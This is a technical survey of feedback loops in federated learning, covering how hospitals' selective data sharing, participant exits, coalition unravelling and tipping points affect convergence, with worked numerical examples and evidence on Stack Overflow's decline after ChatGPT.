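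Suppose the current model in that example is 0.55. The ordinary gradient is 0.013, which would lower the estimate towards the correct value of 0.5. The part that accounts for the hospitals' reaction is −0.037, which makes the total negative, so an algorithm that follows the full gradient would raise the estimate, away from the correct value. The example doesn't satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, so PROFL's guarantee doesn't cover it.

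PROFL's protection against corrupted data could also remove genuine records. Each client scores its records by how far their gradients lie from the average, along the direction in which the gradients vary most. It sorts the scores into a histogram and discards all records from the first sparsely filled segment upwards. In the one-number example, if 5 per cent of a hospital's records were type 1, a histogram with ten segments would put all the type-0 records in the first segment and all the type-1 records in the last. The filter would then discard every type-1 record, though all were genuine.

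Qian and colleagues study problems with two levels, such as choosing a training setting at the upper level and fitting a model with it at the lower level. The data at both levels can react. Let $\bar\varepsilon_c$ and $\bar\varepsilon_d$ be the average sensitivities at the upper and lower levels, weighted by each client's importance. In their first algorithm, clients solve their local problems completely and the server averages the solutions. The error shrinks by a constant factor each round if

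$$C_d\,\bar\varepsilon_d + C_{cd}\,\bar\varepsilon_c\bar\varepsilon_d < \gamma_f,$$

where $\gamma_f$ is the strong convexity of the upper-level risk and the other constants depend on the losses. The second algorithm needs only a few noisy gradient steps per client in each round. It converges at a rate of $1/r$, under a stricter condition that also limits $\bar\varepsilon_c$ by itself.

The first algorithm may converge to the wrong model, because the average of the clients' best models isn't generally the best model for their combined data. If one client's loss is $\tfrac12\theta^2$ and another's is $\tfrac32(\theta-1)^2$, their best models are 0 and 1. The server would average these to 0.5, but 0.75 minimizes the total loss.

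In a synthetic regression with ten clients, the first algorithm converged to numerical precision when both sensitivities were at most 1, but kept oscillating when both were 10. A large lower-level sensitivity could prevent convergence even when the upper-level one was tiny. On Amazon reviews with 20 clients, the second algorithm diverged at a sensitivity of 10, and its accuracy stayed near chance. At lower sensitivities, training that accounted for the shift produced more accurate models than training that ignored it, both on the reviews and on handwritten digits with a small neural network.

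In all these federated methods, the clients' data changes in response to the model, but the clients don't choose what to share. For example, Qian and colleagues simulate this change by shifting the data by a multiple of the current parameters. A client's distribution map could include a hospital's rule for selecting data, but only if the hospital's choice depends solely on the current model.

### Sharing policies have memory

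When participants learn what to share, the current model alone doesn't determine the next pool of data. Suppose two hospitals receive the same model. One has just joined and sends type A data half the time, while the other has learned over a hundred rounds to send it only 30 per cent of the time. A hospital that has left for good is an extreme case, because no later model will bring back its data.

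Brown, Hod and Kalemaj introduced stateful performative prediction in 2022 to handle gradual reactions. In the version that Kehrenberg and colleagues describe, a transition map gives the next distribution from the current model and the previous distribution:

$$Q_t = \mathrm{Tr}(\theta_t, Q_{t-1}).$$

A stable point then becomes a stable pair of a model $\theta$ and a distribution $Q$. The distribution must stay the same while the organiser keeps releasing $\theta$, and $\theta$ must be the best fit to $Q$.

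In a sharing loop, even the previous pool may not contain enough information to predict the next one. Consider two collaborations of two hospitals each. In the first, both hospitals send type A half the time. In the second, one hospital sends it 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent. Both pools are half type A on average. Suppose every hospital has an error of 0.30 after sending type A and 0.10 after sending type B, and updates its policy with a step size of 0.1. Type A's expected fraction of the next pool falls by about 0.0025 in the first collaboration but only 0.0003 in the second, because a softmax policy changes slowly when its probabilities are near 0 or 1. Predicting the next pool would require knowing each hospital's policy, or at least which hospital sent which records.

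Memory can make a loop steadier. Suppose the pool in the one-number example moves only a quarter of the way each round towards the mix that the hospitals' reaction would otherwise produce. With full retraining, the model then follows the same equation as repeated gradient descent with a step of 0.25. As before, this stops the cycle at $k = -8$ but only delays the drift at $k = 8$.

However, memory can also produce chaos. Suppose 70 per cent of patients are type 1, and the hospitals know this. Each round, they add $-u(\theta_t - 0.7)$ to the difference between their preference scores for type 1 and type 0. If the pool is large and the organiser retrains fully, $\theta_{t+1}$ is the probability of sending type 1, and its log-odds equal that difference. The model therefore follows the same equation as in the hedge fund example. It settles at $u = 5$, cycles at $u = 10$ and becomes chaotic at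 $u = 15$. Without memory, a loop with a logistic reaction can only settle or alternate between two values.

The hospitals in Vijayan and Low's framework learn too slowly for this. With two partitions, a step size of 0.1 and errors no larger than 1, one round changes a selection probability by at most about 0.03.

An organiser might try to remove the memory by releasing the same model until the sharing policies settle. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj define the long-run distribution this way and give conditions under which it doesn't depend on the starting point. With learned sharing policies, it can. If a hospital's two partitions give equal errors, every policy has the same expected error, so learning doesn't favour any particular mix, and the final mix depends on the policy's history and on chance. If the errors differ, the policy can take hundreds or thousands of rounds to settle.

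### The participant's theorem

Vijayan and Low's convergence theorem for participants concerns $G$, the expected error under a sharing policy. For a run of $T$ rounds, it gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|\nabla G(\nu_R)\|^2\big] \le \frac{G(\nu_0) - G^* + C}{\sqrt T},$$

where $G^*$ is the lowest possible expected error, $C$ is a constant and $R$ is a round picked at random. So the theorem describes a typical round, not necessarily the last one.

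For a hospital with two partitions and errors between 0 and 1, the general constants give $C = 2.5$, so the bound is at most $3.5/\sqrt T$. The squared slope cannot exceed 0.125 here, so this worst-case bound adds no information until after round 784, which is about 65 years of monthly sharing. Actual learning may be faster, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

The more serious problem is that the proof uses the same $G$ in every round. A hospital's error depends on the model it receives, which depends on the organiser's weights and on the data that other hospitals send. All of these change while the hospital learns. The proof adds up the improvements from round to round, and because each round starts where the previous one ended, everything cancels except the first and last values of $G$. If the objective in round $t$ is $G_t$, the sum also includes

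$$V_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\big[G_t(\nu_t) - G_{t-1}(\nu_t)\big],$$

which is how much the hospital's expected error rises for reasons other than its own latest update. The numerator of the bound then gains a term $\mathbb{E}[V_T]$, so the bound shrinks only if this total grows more slowly than $\sqrt T$.

That isn't guaranteed even if only the other hospitals' policies change. Those hospitals also take steps of size $1/\sqrt T$, so over $T$ rounds their effects can add up to an amount proportional to $\sqrt T$. The extra term in the bound then stays constant however long the run is.

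Suppose two hospitals each choose between two types of data to send. The first has an error of 0.1 when both send the same type and 0.3 otherwise. For the second, these errors are reversed. If the second hospital kept a fixed policy that favoured one type, the first would gradually learn to send that type. But when both learn, the first keeps moving towards the type the second favours, while the second keeps moving away from the type the first favours. With very small learning steps, their average behaviour circles around an even split without getting closer to it.

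### The organiser's theorem

For the organiser, Vijayan and Low bound the gradient of the global risk $J$ at a randomly chosen point in training. The bound has the form

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|\nabla J\|^2\big] \le O\big(T^{-2/5}\big) + A_3\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\lfloor(1-p)\,m_i\rfloor}\right],$$

where $m_i$ is the number of records participant $i$ shares in that round, $p$ is the fraction the organiser uses for training, and the brackets round down to a whole number. The $T^{-2/5}$ part shrinks slowly, since halving it takes almost six times as many rounds and cutting it to a tenth takes about 316 times as many.

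The other part doesn't shrink with $T$. It depends on the number of validation records, so it doubles if every hospital sends half as many. With $p = 0.8$, a hospital that sends four records leaves no whole record for validation, and the bound becomes infinite.

The constant is also large:

$$A_3 = \frac{32B^2}{\lambda^3}\big(7nM^2 + \lambda^3e^2n_b\big),$$

where $B$ bounds the gradient of the loss, $M$ bounds the organiser's error measure, $\lambda$ is the regularisation constant for the weights and $n_b$ is the number of training steps per round. Take three hospitals with $M = 1$, one training step per round, and $\lambda = 0.5$, the largest value the framework allows. The squared gradient can never exceed $B^2$, but the leftover term is larger than that unless each hospital provides about 17,000 validation records every round. With $p = 0.8$, this means sharing about 84,000 records. At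 $\lambda = 0.1$, each hospital would need about two million validation records.

The leftover term may come partly from the proof rather than the algorithm. Independent sampling errors should partly cancel over many rounds, but the proof bounds them by their squares, which can't cancel. A sharper argument might reduce or remove the term.

A more precise argument about sampling wouldn't fix the treatment of feedback, though. Assumption 3.6 is that the organiser's ideal weights correct for selective sharing, and it defines those weights as a function of the model alone. If the hospitals' policies depend on past rounds, the same model can come with different data and so require different weights. The proof bounds the change in the ideal weights by the change in the model, but the weights could also change while the model stayed the same, because the hospitals were still learning.

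### What joint convergence would require

A proof that the whole loop settles would have to cover the model, the organiser's weights and every hospital's preference scores as they all update together. Proving that each one settles when the others are held fixed would not be enough.

One standard approach is to let the processes learn at very different speeds. If the model changed slowly enough, the hospitals could settle on a response to each version, and the pool would again depend only on the current model. Vijayan and Low use a smaller step size for the organiser's model ($T^{-3/5}$) than for the hospitals ($T^{-1/2}$), but the two differ only by a factor of $T^{1/10}$. In a run of 100 rounds, the step sizes are about 0.06 and 0.10, and a tenfold difference would require ten billion rounds. The organiser may also take several training steps per round, which narrows the difference in speed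 further.

Even with perfect separation, a stable point may not exist, because the long-run distribution map can have a jump. A hospital that learns for long enough will almost always send whichever partition gives the lower error. If a small change in the model reverses the order of the two errors, the hospital's settled policy switches from nearly all type A to nearly all type B.

A penalty on extreme policies could smooth out the jump. Suppose each hospital minimised its expected error minus $\tau$ times the entropy of its policy, where entropy is highest when both partitions are equally likely. For fixed errors $e_A$ and $e_B$, it would settle on sending type A with probability

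$$q = \frac{1}{1+e^{(e_A-e_B)/\tau}}.$$

This is a logistic reaction like the one in the one-number example, and a larger $\tau$ makes it milder. If the errors changed smoothly with the model and $\tau$ were large enough, the average sensitivity could fall below $\gamma/\beta$. The proof would still have to show that the hospitals settle with one another for each version of the model. The two-hospital example shows that we can't assume they do.

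## When do participants stop sharing?

In Vijayan and Low's framework, every hospital sends something every round, so the organiser never runs out of data. Real participants can leave, either because the model is already good enough for them or because they could do better alone. Each exit can give the remaining participants less reason to stay.

### Leaving with a good model

Han and colleagues study participants who leave because they are satisfied. Let $F_m(w)$ be the average loss of model $w$ on participant $m$'s own data. The participant leaves permanently as soon as it receives a model with

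$$F_m(w) \le \epsilon.$$

The rule assumes that a model meeting the target has a fixed value, further improvement adds no value, and each round of training has a cost. The organiser can't take back a model it has already sent.

An exit is harmless if the final model still meets the target for everyone, including the participants who left. In one of the paper's examples, the first participant's data covers a disc, while the second's consists of two opposite points on the disc's edge. Any linear classifier that satisfies the first participant also satisfies the second, so the second participant's exit is harmless.

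A participant's exit does harm when it removes information that nobody else has. In one example, a single straight line classifies two participants' combined data perfectly. Either participant's data alone also fits other lines, and the line with the widest margin for one participant misclassifies 20 per cent of the other's points. If the other participant leaves and training settles on that line, the average error across both participants is 10 per cent.

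A version of a third example shows how ordinary averaging leads to this. The model has two parameters, $w_1$ and $w_2$, and the participants' losses are

$$F_1 = \max(w_2,\,0), \qquad F_2 = \max(w_1 - w_2,\,0).$$

Both losses are zero at $(0,0)$. Suppose training starts at $(2,1)$, where both are 1, and each participant leaves once its loss falls to 0.1. The average of the two gradients is $(\tfrac12, 0)$, so training lowers $w_1$ and doesn't change $w_2$. Participant 2's loss falls while participant 1's stays at 1. Participant 2 leaves at $(1.1, 1)$. Training then uses only participant 1's gradient, which lowers $w_2$ until participant 1's loss also reaches 0.1, at $(1.1, 0.1)$. By then the model's loss on participant 2's data has risen back to 1.

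Both participants got what they wanted, because participant 2 still has its copy of the model from the round when it left. The organiser's final model has an average loss of 0.55 and would be of little use to a new hospital with patients like participant 2's.

Han and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, to test how exits affect accuracy. Participants trained a two-layer network by federated averaging, with five local steps per round, and left when they reached a threshold of 0.2. Average accuracy peaked at about 46 per cent before the first exit and fell to about 22 per cent after 500 iterations, compared with 10 per cent for random guessing. Accuracy on the wider population fell similarly. In further runs, each repeated ten times, a looser threshold almost always led to lower final accuracy because participants could leave sooner.

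The participants had very different data, with heterogeneity set to $q = 0.9$, and exits probably matter less when everyone's data is similar. For anyone repeating the experiment, the appendix's formula for constructing each participant's data probably has $q$ reversed. As printed, each participant keeps a fraction $1-q$ of its own images and draws the rest from a common mixture, so $q = 0.9$ would make the participants' data nearly alike, whereas the main text treats a high $q$ as more uneven.

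### Making satisfied participants wait

The paper's remedy, ADA-GD, changes how the organiser combines gradients. Each round, the organiser collects every participant's loss and gradient and predicts who might leave after the next step. With a step size of $\eta$ and a safety margin $\delta$, it flags participant $m$ if

$$F_m(w) - \eta\,\|\nabla F_m(w)\| \le \epsilon + \delta.$$

If the algorithm flags nobody, it takes a step along the average gradient, with a cap on the length. If it flags everybody, it stops and keeps the model. If it flags only some participants, it adds up the gradients of the others and removes any part that lies along the flagged participants' gradients, so the step is perpendicular to each flagged gradient. A convex loss can't fall along a direction perpendicular to its gradient, so the flagged participants don't reach their target early.

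In the two-parameter example, participant 2's gradient is $(1,-1)$. Once the organiser flags this gradient, participant 1's gradient changes from $(0,1)$ to $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, so $w_1$ and $w_2$ decrease by equal amounts. Participant 2's loss depends on the difference between them, so it stays just above its target while participant 1's loss falls. Training stops near $(0,0)$ with both participants still present.

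Han and colleagues prove that no participant leaves and that the final average loss is at most $\epsilon + 3\delta$. In a test with two participants and two CIFAR-10 classes, one participant left around iteration 130 under federated averaging, and accuracy then declined. Under ADA-GD, both participants stayed and accuracy kept improving. Federated averaging could also avoid exits with small enough steps, but ADA-GD could take considerably larger steps and ended with a better model.

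The proof, however, assumes that the losses are convex and smooth, that the organiser sees exact gradients, that a single model has zero loss for everyone, and that the starting model satisfies no participant. It also assumes that, away from the shared optimum, the participants' non-zero gradients are linearly independent, which fails if two hospitals have identical patients. Even under these assumptions, the theorem gives no rate of convergence.

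ADA-GD also relies on participants to report their losses honestly. A hospital that overstated its loss would avoid the flag, get a good model early and leave. An honest hospital might reasonably object that the method keeps its model slightly worse than it needs until everyone else has caught up.

More recent work mostly deals with the damage after a participant leaves. In *Mitigating Persistent Client Dropout in Asynchronous Decentralized Federated Learning* (2025), the remaining participants reconstruct stand-in data from the lost participant's last model or gradients. This worked with both logistic regression and a small neural network in experiments where one participant left permanently after the fifth round. But a hospital that left over privacy concerns would probably object to an attempt to recreate its records. The survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025)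 suggests reweighting the remaining participants, but this can't help if the only participant with some type of data has left. It also warns that attackers may time their exits to disrupt training.

Han and colleagues don't see participants leaving as a problem for federations with a small, fixed set of organisations, which fits the contracts that Kuo and colleagues' interviewees described. The COVID-19 study that Han and colleagues have in mind falls between those federations and a network of millions of phones, because the hospitals in it represent many more.

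### How a coalition unravels

Participants may also leave because the shared model is worse than one they could train alone. Those with the best data may leave first. George Akerlof described this pattern in his 1970 paper on second-hand cars. Buyers who can't judge quality offer what an average car is worth, owners of good cars refuse, and the average quality of the cars still for sale drops, which lowers the price buyers will offer.

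Capitaine, Boursier and colleagues (2024), in *Unravelling in Collaborative Learning*, show that collaborative learning can go the same way. Participant $j$'s data has a mismatch $d_j$, which is the largest difference, over all the models under consideration, between a model's risk on that data and its risk on the target distribution. If the participant trains alone on $n$ records, its model's risk exceeds the best possible by at most

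$$2\left[\frac{\alpha}{(1+n)^{\gamma}} + \beta + d_j\right]$$

with high probability, where $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ depend on the learning problem. For a coalition, the total number of records replaces $n$, and the average mismatch, weighted by records, replaces $d_j$. Joining therefore gives a participant a larger sample but exposes it to everyone else's mismatch.

If the organiser knew every $d_j$, it would admit everyone but collect data only from the $L$ participants with the best data. In the paper's simplified version of this scheme, contributor $j$ supplies

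$$n_j = \frac{\bar N}{L} + \frac{2a}{c}\,(d_j - \bar d)$$

records. Here $\bar N$ is the total the organiser wants, $\bar d$ is the contributors' average mismatch, $a$ is how much participants value accuracy and $c$ is the cost of a record. This is the most that each contributor would be willing to give. Those with better data give less, because they gain less from the others.

The scheme fails when $d_j$ is private and the organiser has to ask for it. A contributor that claims a smaller mismatch has to supply fewer records, so every contributor claims the smallest possible one. The organiser can't tell them apart, so it requests $\bar N/L$ records from each. At that amount, a participant with average data gains nothing by joining, and anyone with better data would do better alone.

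Suppose five hospitals have mismatches of 0, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20, and the organiser wants data from all of them. The average is 0.10, and the two hospitals below it leave. The average of the remaining three is 0.15, so the hospital with 0.10 leaves. This raises the average to 0.175, and the hospital with 0.15 leaves too, so the only data left is the worst, from the hospital with 0.20.

Capitaine and colleagues prove that in every pure Nash equilibrium, the coalition is either empty or contains only the participant with the worst data. In a pure Nash equilibrium, each participant makes a definite choice, and none could do better by changing its choice alone. At an equilibrium, all contributors must claim the same smallest mismatch and understate their true mismatch by the same amount. Their true mismatches would then be equal, but the paper assumes that no two participants have the same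 true mismatch, so there can be at most one contributor.

The result is so stark partly because the organiser takes everything that participants are willing to give, so even a slight advantage in data quality is a reason to leave. Suppose instead that it requested only the $n$ records each hospital would have collected anyway. A hospital would then stay as long as its mismatch was below the average by no more than

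$$\alpha\left[\frac{1}{(1+n)^{\gamma}} - \frac{1}{(1+N)^{\gamma}}\right],$$

where $N$ is the coalition's total. With five hospitals, 99 records each, $\alpha = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, this margin is about 0.016. The five hospitals above would still unravel, but five with mismatches spread evenly from 0 to 0.02 would all stay.

### Testing a small sample

Capitaine and colleagues propose measuring data quality instead of asking participants to report it. Each participant that joins starts by sending a small sample, which the organiser compares with a few records from the target distribution. Payments could also work, but the researchers rule them out.

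For classification with two classes, the organiser flips all the labels in the participant's sample, adds the target records and looks for the classifier with the lowest combined error. The estimated mismatch is

$$\hat d_j = 1 - \min_g\left[\hat R_0(g) + \hat R_{j-}(g)\right],$$

where $\hat R_0$ is the error on the target records and $\hat R_{j-}$ the error on the flipped sample. If the participant's data agrees with the target, flipping its labels makes the two sets contradict each other. A classifier that is right about one is wrong about the other, the two errors add up to about 1, and the estimate is close to zero. If the best classifier manages errors of 0.45 and 0.40, the estimate is 0.15.

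The organiser then uses these estimates to decide how much more data to request. It deliberately errs towards requesting too little, so that a bad estimate won't make anyone leave. Under this scheme, everyone joining is a Nash equilibrium with high probability. The theorem doesn't exclude other equilibria, so the participants could still settle on a worse one.

A larger test sample from the participant helps little when the organiser has few target records. One part of the bound on the estimation error shrinks as the participant sends more records, but another shrinks only as the organiser gets more target records.

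The test also assumes that each participant sends a random sample of its own data, but in a sharing loop, participants choose what to send. A hospital could pass the test with its most typical records and then share different data, so the organiser would need to draw the sample itself or keep testing in later rounds.

### When nobody wants to go first

A hospital's decision to join also depends on who else is taking part. Yi, Niu and Wei (2025), in *Incentive Analysis for Agent Participation in Federated Learning*, consider participants with $n$ records each, whose data averages $\mu_i$ are evenly spaced at a distance $\Delta$. Training alone costs a participant $a/n$ in expected loss, where $a$ depends on the task. In a group of $k$ participants, including itself, its cost is

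$$\frac{a}{kn} + |\mu_i - \bar\mu|,$$

where $\bar\mu$ is the group's average. A larger group has more data, but its model may suit the participant less well.

Zero participation is always an equilibrium here, because a hospital that joined alone would be in a group of one and have the same cost as if it had stayed out. This equilibrium is fragile, though, because two neighbours who joined together would both gain whenever $\Delta < a/n$.

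In the other equilibria, a run of neighbours takes part and everyone else trains alone. Yi and colleagues illustrate their formula with 25 hospitals, 100 records each and $a = 790$, which gives a hospital training alone a cost of 7.9. At $\Delta = 2$, groups of seven are stable. The hospitals at either end of the group have a cost of 7.13, while the nearest outsider would raise its cost from 7.9 to 7.99 by joining. If every hospital had 200 records, the stable size would fall to three, because hospitals with more data of their own need each other less.

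Any seven neighbouring hospitals can form the group. If the seven at one end do, the average of their data is 18 units from the average for all 25 hospitals, and none of the other 18 hospitals has a reason to join and correct it. So participation can be stable even when the pooled data are very unrepresentative.

### Tipping points

Suppose now that participants decide afresh each round after seeing how many took part in the last one. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning*, describe this with a participation map,

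$$x_{t+1} = F(x_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the fraction taking part in round $t$. Each participant has its own threshold and joins if the expected gain exceeds it. The gain depends on $x_t$, since more participants usually mean a better model.

For example, suppose each hospital joins if enough others took part last time. The required fractions vary around an average of 40 per cent, so that

$$F(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(x-0.4)}}.$$

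Participation then has two stable levels, at about 2 and 99.7 per cent. Between them is a tipping point at about 33 per cent. Participation at exactly that level stays there if undisturbed, but moves away after any disturbance.

| Taking part at first | Next five rounds | Where participation settles |
|---|---|---|
| 36% | 40%, 50%, 74%, 97%, 99.7% | 99.7% |
| 30% | 27%, 21%, 13%, 6%, 3% | 2% |

A collaboration that started with 30 per cent of the hospitals would fail, even though the same hospitals would sustain it if slightly more of them had joined at the start. A large temporary disruption could also push a thriving collaboration below the tipping point. Kim and colleagues call the resulting collapse a domino exit.

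Slowly rising costs can have the same effect with little warning. If they raise the average required fraction from 40 per cent to just under 68 per cent, participation falls only from 99.7 to 89 per cent. Beyond that, the upper level disappears and participation falls almost to zero. Returning costs to their original level wouldn't restore participation. The lower level disappears only when the average required fraction drops below about 32 per cent, so the organiser would have to make participation more attractive than it was at first, or persuade many hospitals to return at once.

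Tipping is impossible if the map is a contraction, which here means its slope is always below 1. The slope stays below 1 when the hospitals' requirements differ more from one another. For example, if the 10 in the formula were a 3, participation would settle at about 73 per cent from any starting point.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their model is stylised. It gives every participant the same expected gain and counts participants without accounting for whose data they bring. In their model, a better shared model attracts hospitals, whereas in Han and colleagues' it lets them leave. The difference depends on whether a hospital has to keep taking part to keep benefiting. A hospital has reason to stay if it needs regular updates, but little reason if it can use its last copy for years.

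### Sharing that never settles

Participation may also never settle at any level. *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* (Procaccia, Shao and Shapira, 2025) gives an example with three participants, each of which wants a sufficiently accurate model while contributing as few records as possible. Participant 1 reaches its target if either it or participant 2 contributes a record. Participant 2 can rely on participant 3 in the same way, and participant 3 on participant 1.

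Each participant therefore wants to contribute only if the next one doesn't, with participant 1 following participant 3. If participant 1 contributes, participant 3 won't, so participant 2 will, and participant 1 then has no need to. If participant 1 doesn't contribute, participant 3 will, so participant 2 won't, and participant 1 then wants to. No set of choices suits all three, and if they took turns revising their decisions, they would keep cycling through the same choices.

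An equilibrium exists if participants choose at random whether to contribute. Suppose a record costs a fifth of what a good model is worth. Each participant then contributes with probability 0.8. For each participant, there is a 4 per cent chance that neither it nor the participant it relies on contributes, which leaves it without a good enough model.

Even when a stable outcome exists, it can be wasteful. In another of the paper's examples, the data contains two kinds of case. Alice sees the first kind 98 per cent of the time, Bob sees the second kind just as often, and both need a model trained on both kinds. If they contribute one record each, they have a 96 per cent chance of covering both kinds. If Bob contributes nothing, Alice needs about 160 records for the same chance. That is also an equilibrium, since Bob has no reason to start contributing and Alice can't safely contribute less.

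### Stack Overflow after ChatGPT

These models all depend on assumptions about what participants want. Some field evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site for programmers. Developers of language models have trained on its posts, and people can now ask those language models many of the same questions in private.

del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, compared Stack Overflow with four similar sites before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Two were Russian and Chinese programming sites, whose users had restricted access to ChatGPT. The others covered mathematics, which ChatGPT then handled badly. Weekly posts on Stack Overflow fell from around 60,000 to 40,000 within six months. Relative to the comparison sites, the drop averaged 15 per cent over the period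 and reached about 25 per cent by the end. The true effect may be larger, since ChatGPT probably drew some users away from the comparison sites too.

Votes on posts hardly changed, which suggests that ChatGPT wasn't just replacing bad questions. Relative to the comparison sites, posts fell by a little over a fifth among people with between 1 and 100 earlier posts, by 15 per cent among people with more than 100, and by 8 per cent among first-time posters. Posts about the most widely used programming languages, for which ChatGPT had the most training data, tended to fall most.

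Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, compared activity with the same months of the previous year and also found a marked drop in questions on Stack Overflow. Daily visits fell by about 12 per cent. They found no sign of a decline in Reddit communities on the same programming topics. They attribute the difference to stronger social ties on Reddit, which is plausible, but they measured posting volumes and not the ties.

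The two studies disagree about newcomers, and neither settles the question. Burtch and colleagues found that the average age of the accounts asking questions rose after ChatGPT's release, and concluded that newer users were the most likely to leave. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that first-time posters were the least affected. The studies use different comparison groups and define new users differently.

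Stack Overflow received 1,442 questions in July 2026, about 99 per cent below its 2014 peak, according to the trade news site PPC Land. ChatGPT can't explain the whole decline, because The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* dates its start to around 2014, and Techzine reports that many users also blame hostile moderators. The 25 per cent estimate covers a much shorter period but is better evidence of ChatGPT's effect.

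### A different mix of questions

The kinds of questions people ask have changed along with the number. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to rate the difficulty of 54,600 Python questions from the two years before ChatGPT's release and the three years after it.

| Difficulty | Before ChatGPT | Three years later |
|---|---|---|
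| Basic | 33% | 7% |
| Intermediate | 53% | 35% |
| Advanced | 15% | 54% |

(The middle column doesn't add up to exactly 100 because its first two figures are averages over the earlier period and its third is a starting level.) The code in the questions also became more complex. Topics that had been common on the site before ChatGPT's release lost share to rare ones, and the decline in easy questions sped up significantly only within the common topics. The researchers repeated the topic analysis on an earlier period and found no similar shift.

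These figures are shares of all questions, so the number of advanced questions can fall even as their share rises. According to figures that PPC Land cites, the number of questions on the site fell by 81.5 per cent in the year to December 2025 alone. If Python questions declined in line with the rest of the site, the number of advanced ones fell by at least a third from its level before ChatGPT.

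The people writing answers may also have changed. Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, sorted users by what they did in the year before ChatGPT's release. In the following year, people who had mainly asked questions asked fewer and answered more, while people who had mainly answered posted fewer answers. Some of this could be regression to the mean. People who almost only asked questions one year are likely to have a more mixed record the next, and because the second year began on the day of ChatGPT's release, this shift would coincide with any effect of ChatGPT.

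A second finding is harder to explain that way. The former askers' answers became more similar to the ones GPT-3.5 gave to the same questions, and the people who asked those questions accepted a smaller share of them. Stack Overflow had banned AI-generated posts, but a model probably produced some of the site's new data. A developer that trained on this data would be training partly on earlier models' output.

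### How far the comparison goes

As in Han and colleagues' model, people contribute less to Stack Overflow once a machine learning model meets their needs. Their exits are less final, however, because a programmer who asks ChatGPT about Python today can still post a question about an obscure database tomorrow.

Programmers on Stack Overflow have no contract with the model's developer and can use the model whether or not they post, but an organiser can require hospitals to contribute a certain amount and can withhold new versions from those that don't. Hospitals also collect records as they treat patients, so they will still have records to share if the model improves, but a programming question that ChatGPT answers in private may never become public data.

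Lost contributions could change the mix of training data quite differently in a federation than on Stack Overflow. Stack Overflow still receives some of the questions that models answer badly, which are probably the most useful for training the next model. But when a hospital leaves a federation, the federation loses the hospital's difficult cases along with its routine ones.

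## How can a settled loop mislead the learner?

Lee and Zrnic describe the learner's goal in standard performative prediction as a model that performs well on the population after its release has changed that population, so minimising loss on the resulting data is right. In a sharing loop, that loss can be the wrong target, because the sample may have changed while the population stayed the same. An organiser who follows the theory to a stable point can therefore still end up with the wrong model.

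### A stable model with the wrong answer

Suppose half of all patients are type 1, and the organiser again estimates that share with a single number $\theta$, using half squared error. The hospitals tend to hold back type 1, but they send more of it when the model's estimate is higher, so type 1 makes up

$$s(\theta) = 0.2 + 0.4\,\theta$$

of the next pool. If the first model is exactly right, at 0.5, retraining moves it to 0.40, 0.36 and 0.34, and it settles at 1/3. The sensitivity is only 0.4, so the convergence theorem applies and there is no other stable point.

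The two risks are

$$\text{pool risk} = \tfrac12\big[(\theta-s)^2 + s(1-s)\big], \qquad \text{global risk} = \tfrac12\big[(\theta-\tfrac12)^2 + \tfrac14\big].$$

Substituting $s(\theta)$ reduces the pool risk to $0.1(1+\theta^2)$, which is lowest at $\theta = 0$.

| Model | Type 1 in the next pool | Pool risk | Global risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (correct) | 40% | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 1/3 (stable point) | 33% | 0.111 | 0.139 |
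| 0 (performative optimum) | 20% | 0.100 | 0.250 |

An organiser that switched from the correct model to the performative optimum would report a 20 per cent improvement in the measured score while doubling the risk for actual patients.

Here both the optimum and retraining give the wrong answer. In the earlier logistic example with $k = 3$, the optimum was wrong, but retraining still found the right answer because the hospitals' reaction was balanced around 0.5.

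### The reward for predictable data

*On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues, 2025) explains why the optimum drifts towards an extreme. The expected squared error has two parts, the model's error about the average, $(\theta-s)^2$, and the unpredictability of individual outcomes, $s(1-s)$. Normally a learner can reduce only the first part. If the data reacts to the model, the learner can also reduce the second by making the outcomes more alike.

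After halving, the correct model's pool risk is 0.125, with 0.005 from error and 0.120 from unpredictability. The optimum's pool risk is 0.100, with 0.020 from error and 0.080 from unpredictability. The optimum has a larger error, but its risk is still lower because its pool is so lopsided that outcomes are easier to predict.

If the reaction has the form $s = \tfrac12 + b + a(\theta-\tfrac12)$, the stable point is $b/(1-a)$ away from one half and the optimum is $b/(1-2a)$ away, unless that would put the optimum below 0 or above 1. In the example, $b = -0.1$ and $a = 0.4$. When $a$ exceeds one half, the optimum is always at 0 or 1.

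If the hospitals push against the model, $a$ is negative and the optimum moves towards one half. With $a = -0.4$ and the same $b$, the stable point is 0.43, and the optimum, at 0.44, happens to be slightly closer to the truth.

Tsoy and colleagues study outcomes that respond to predictions. In their setting, the worked example's 1/3 is the share of type 1 that the population would have if the model had no influence, so plain retraining gives an unbiased answer. They also discuss a drug company whose exaggerated estimate strengthens the placebo effect, so some patients do get better. In a sharing loop, an exaggerated estimate changes only which records the learner receives.

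Testing each model on data collected before anyone has reacted to it removes the learner's incentive to distort the model, but only if the learner looks just one round ahead. Tsoy and colleagues show that a learner planning for two rounds will bias its first model to make the second round's data easier to predict.

### Why validation on shared data can't reveal the error

An organiser would normally hold back part of the pool to test the model. At the stable point, a third of the test records are type 1 and the model's estimate is one third, so it looks perfectly calibrated. If someone proposed the correct model, it would score 0.125 on the same records and the organiser would reject it.

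Fybish and Susnjak list inflated performance metrics among the general risks of models that influence their own data. In a sharing loop, no metric solves this problem, because selective sharing can produce the same pool as a different mix of patients would, as in the earlier comparison of four hospitals.

Experiments with different models don't resolve this either. The organiser could release many models and learn the line $0.2 + 0.4\theta$ exactly, but the line doesn't reveal that the true share is 0.5. A learner that knows the whole distribution map can work out the best model in ordinary performative prediction, but not in a sharing loop.

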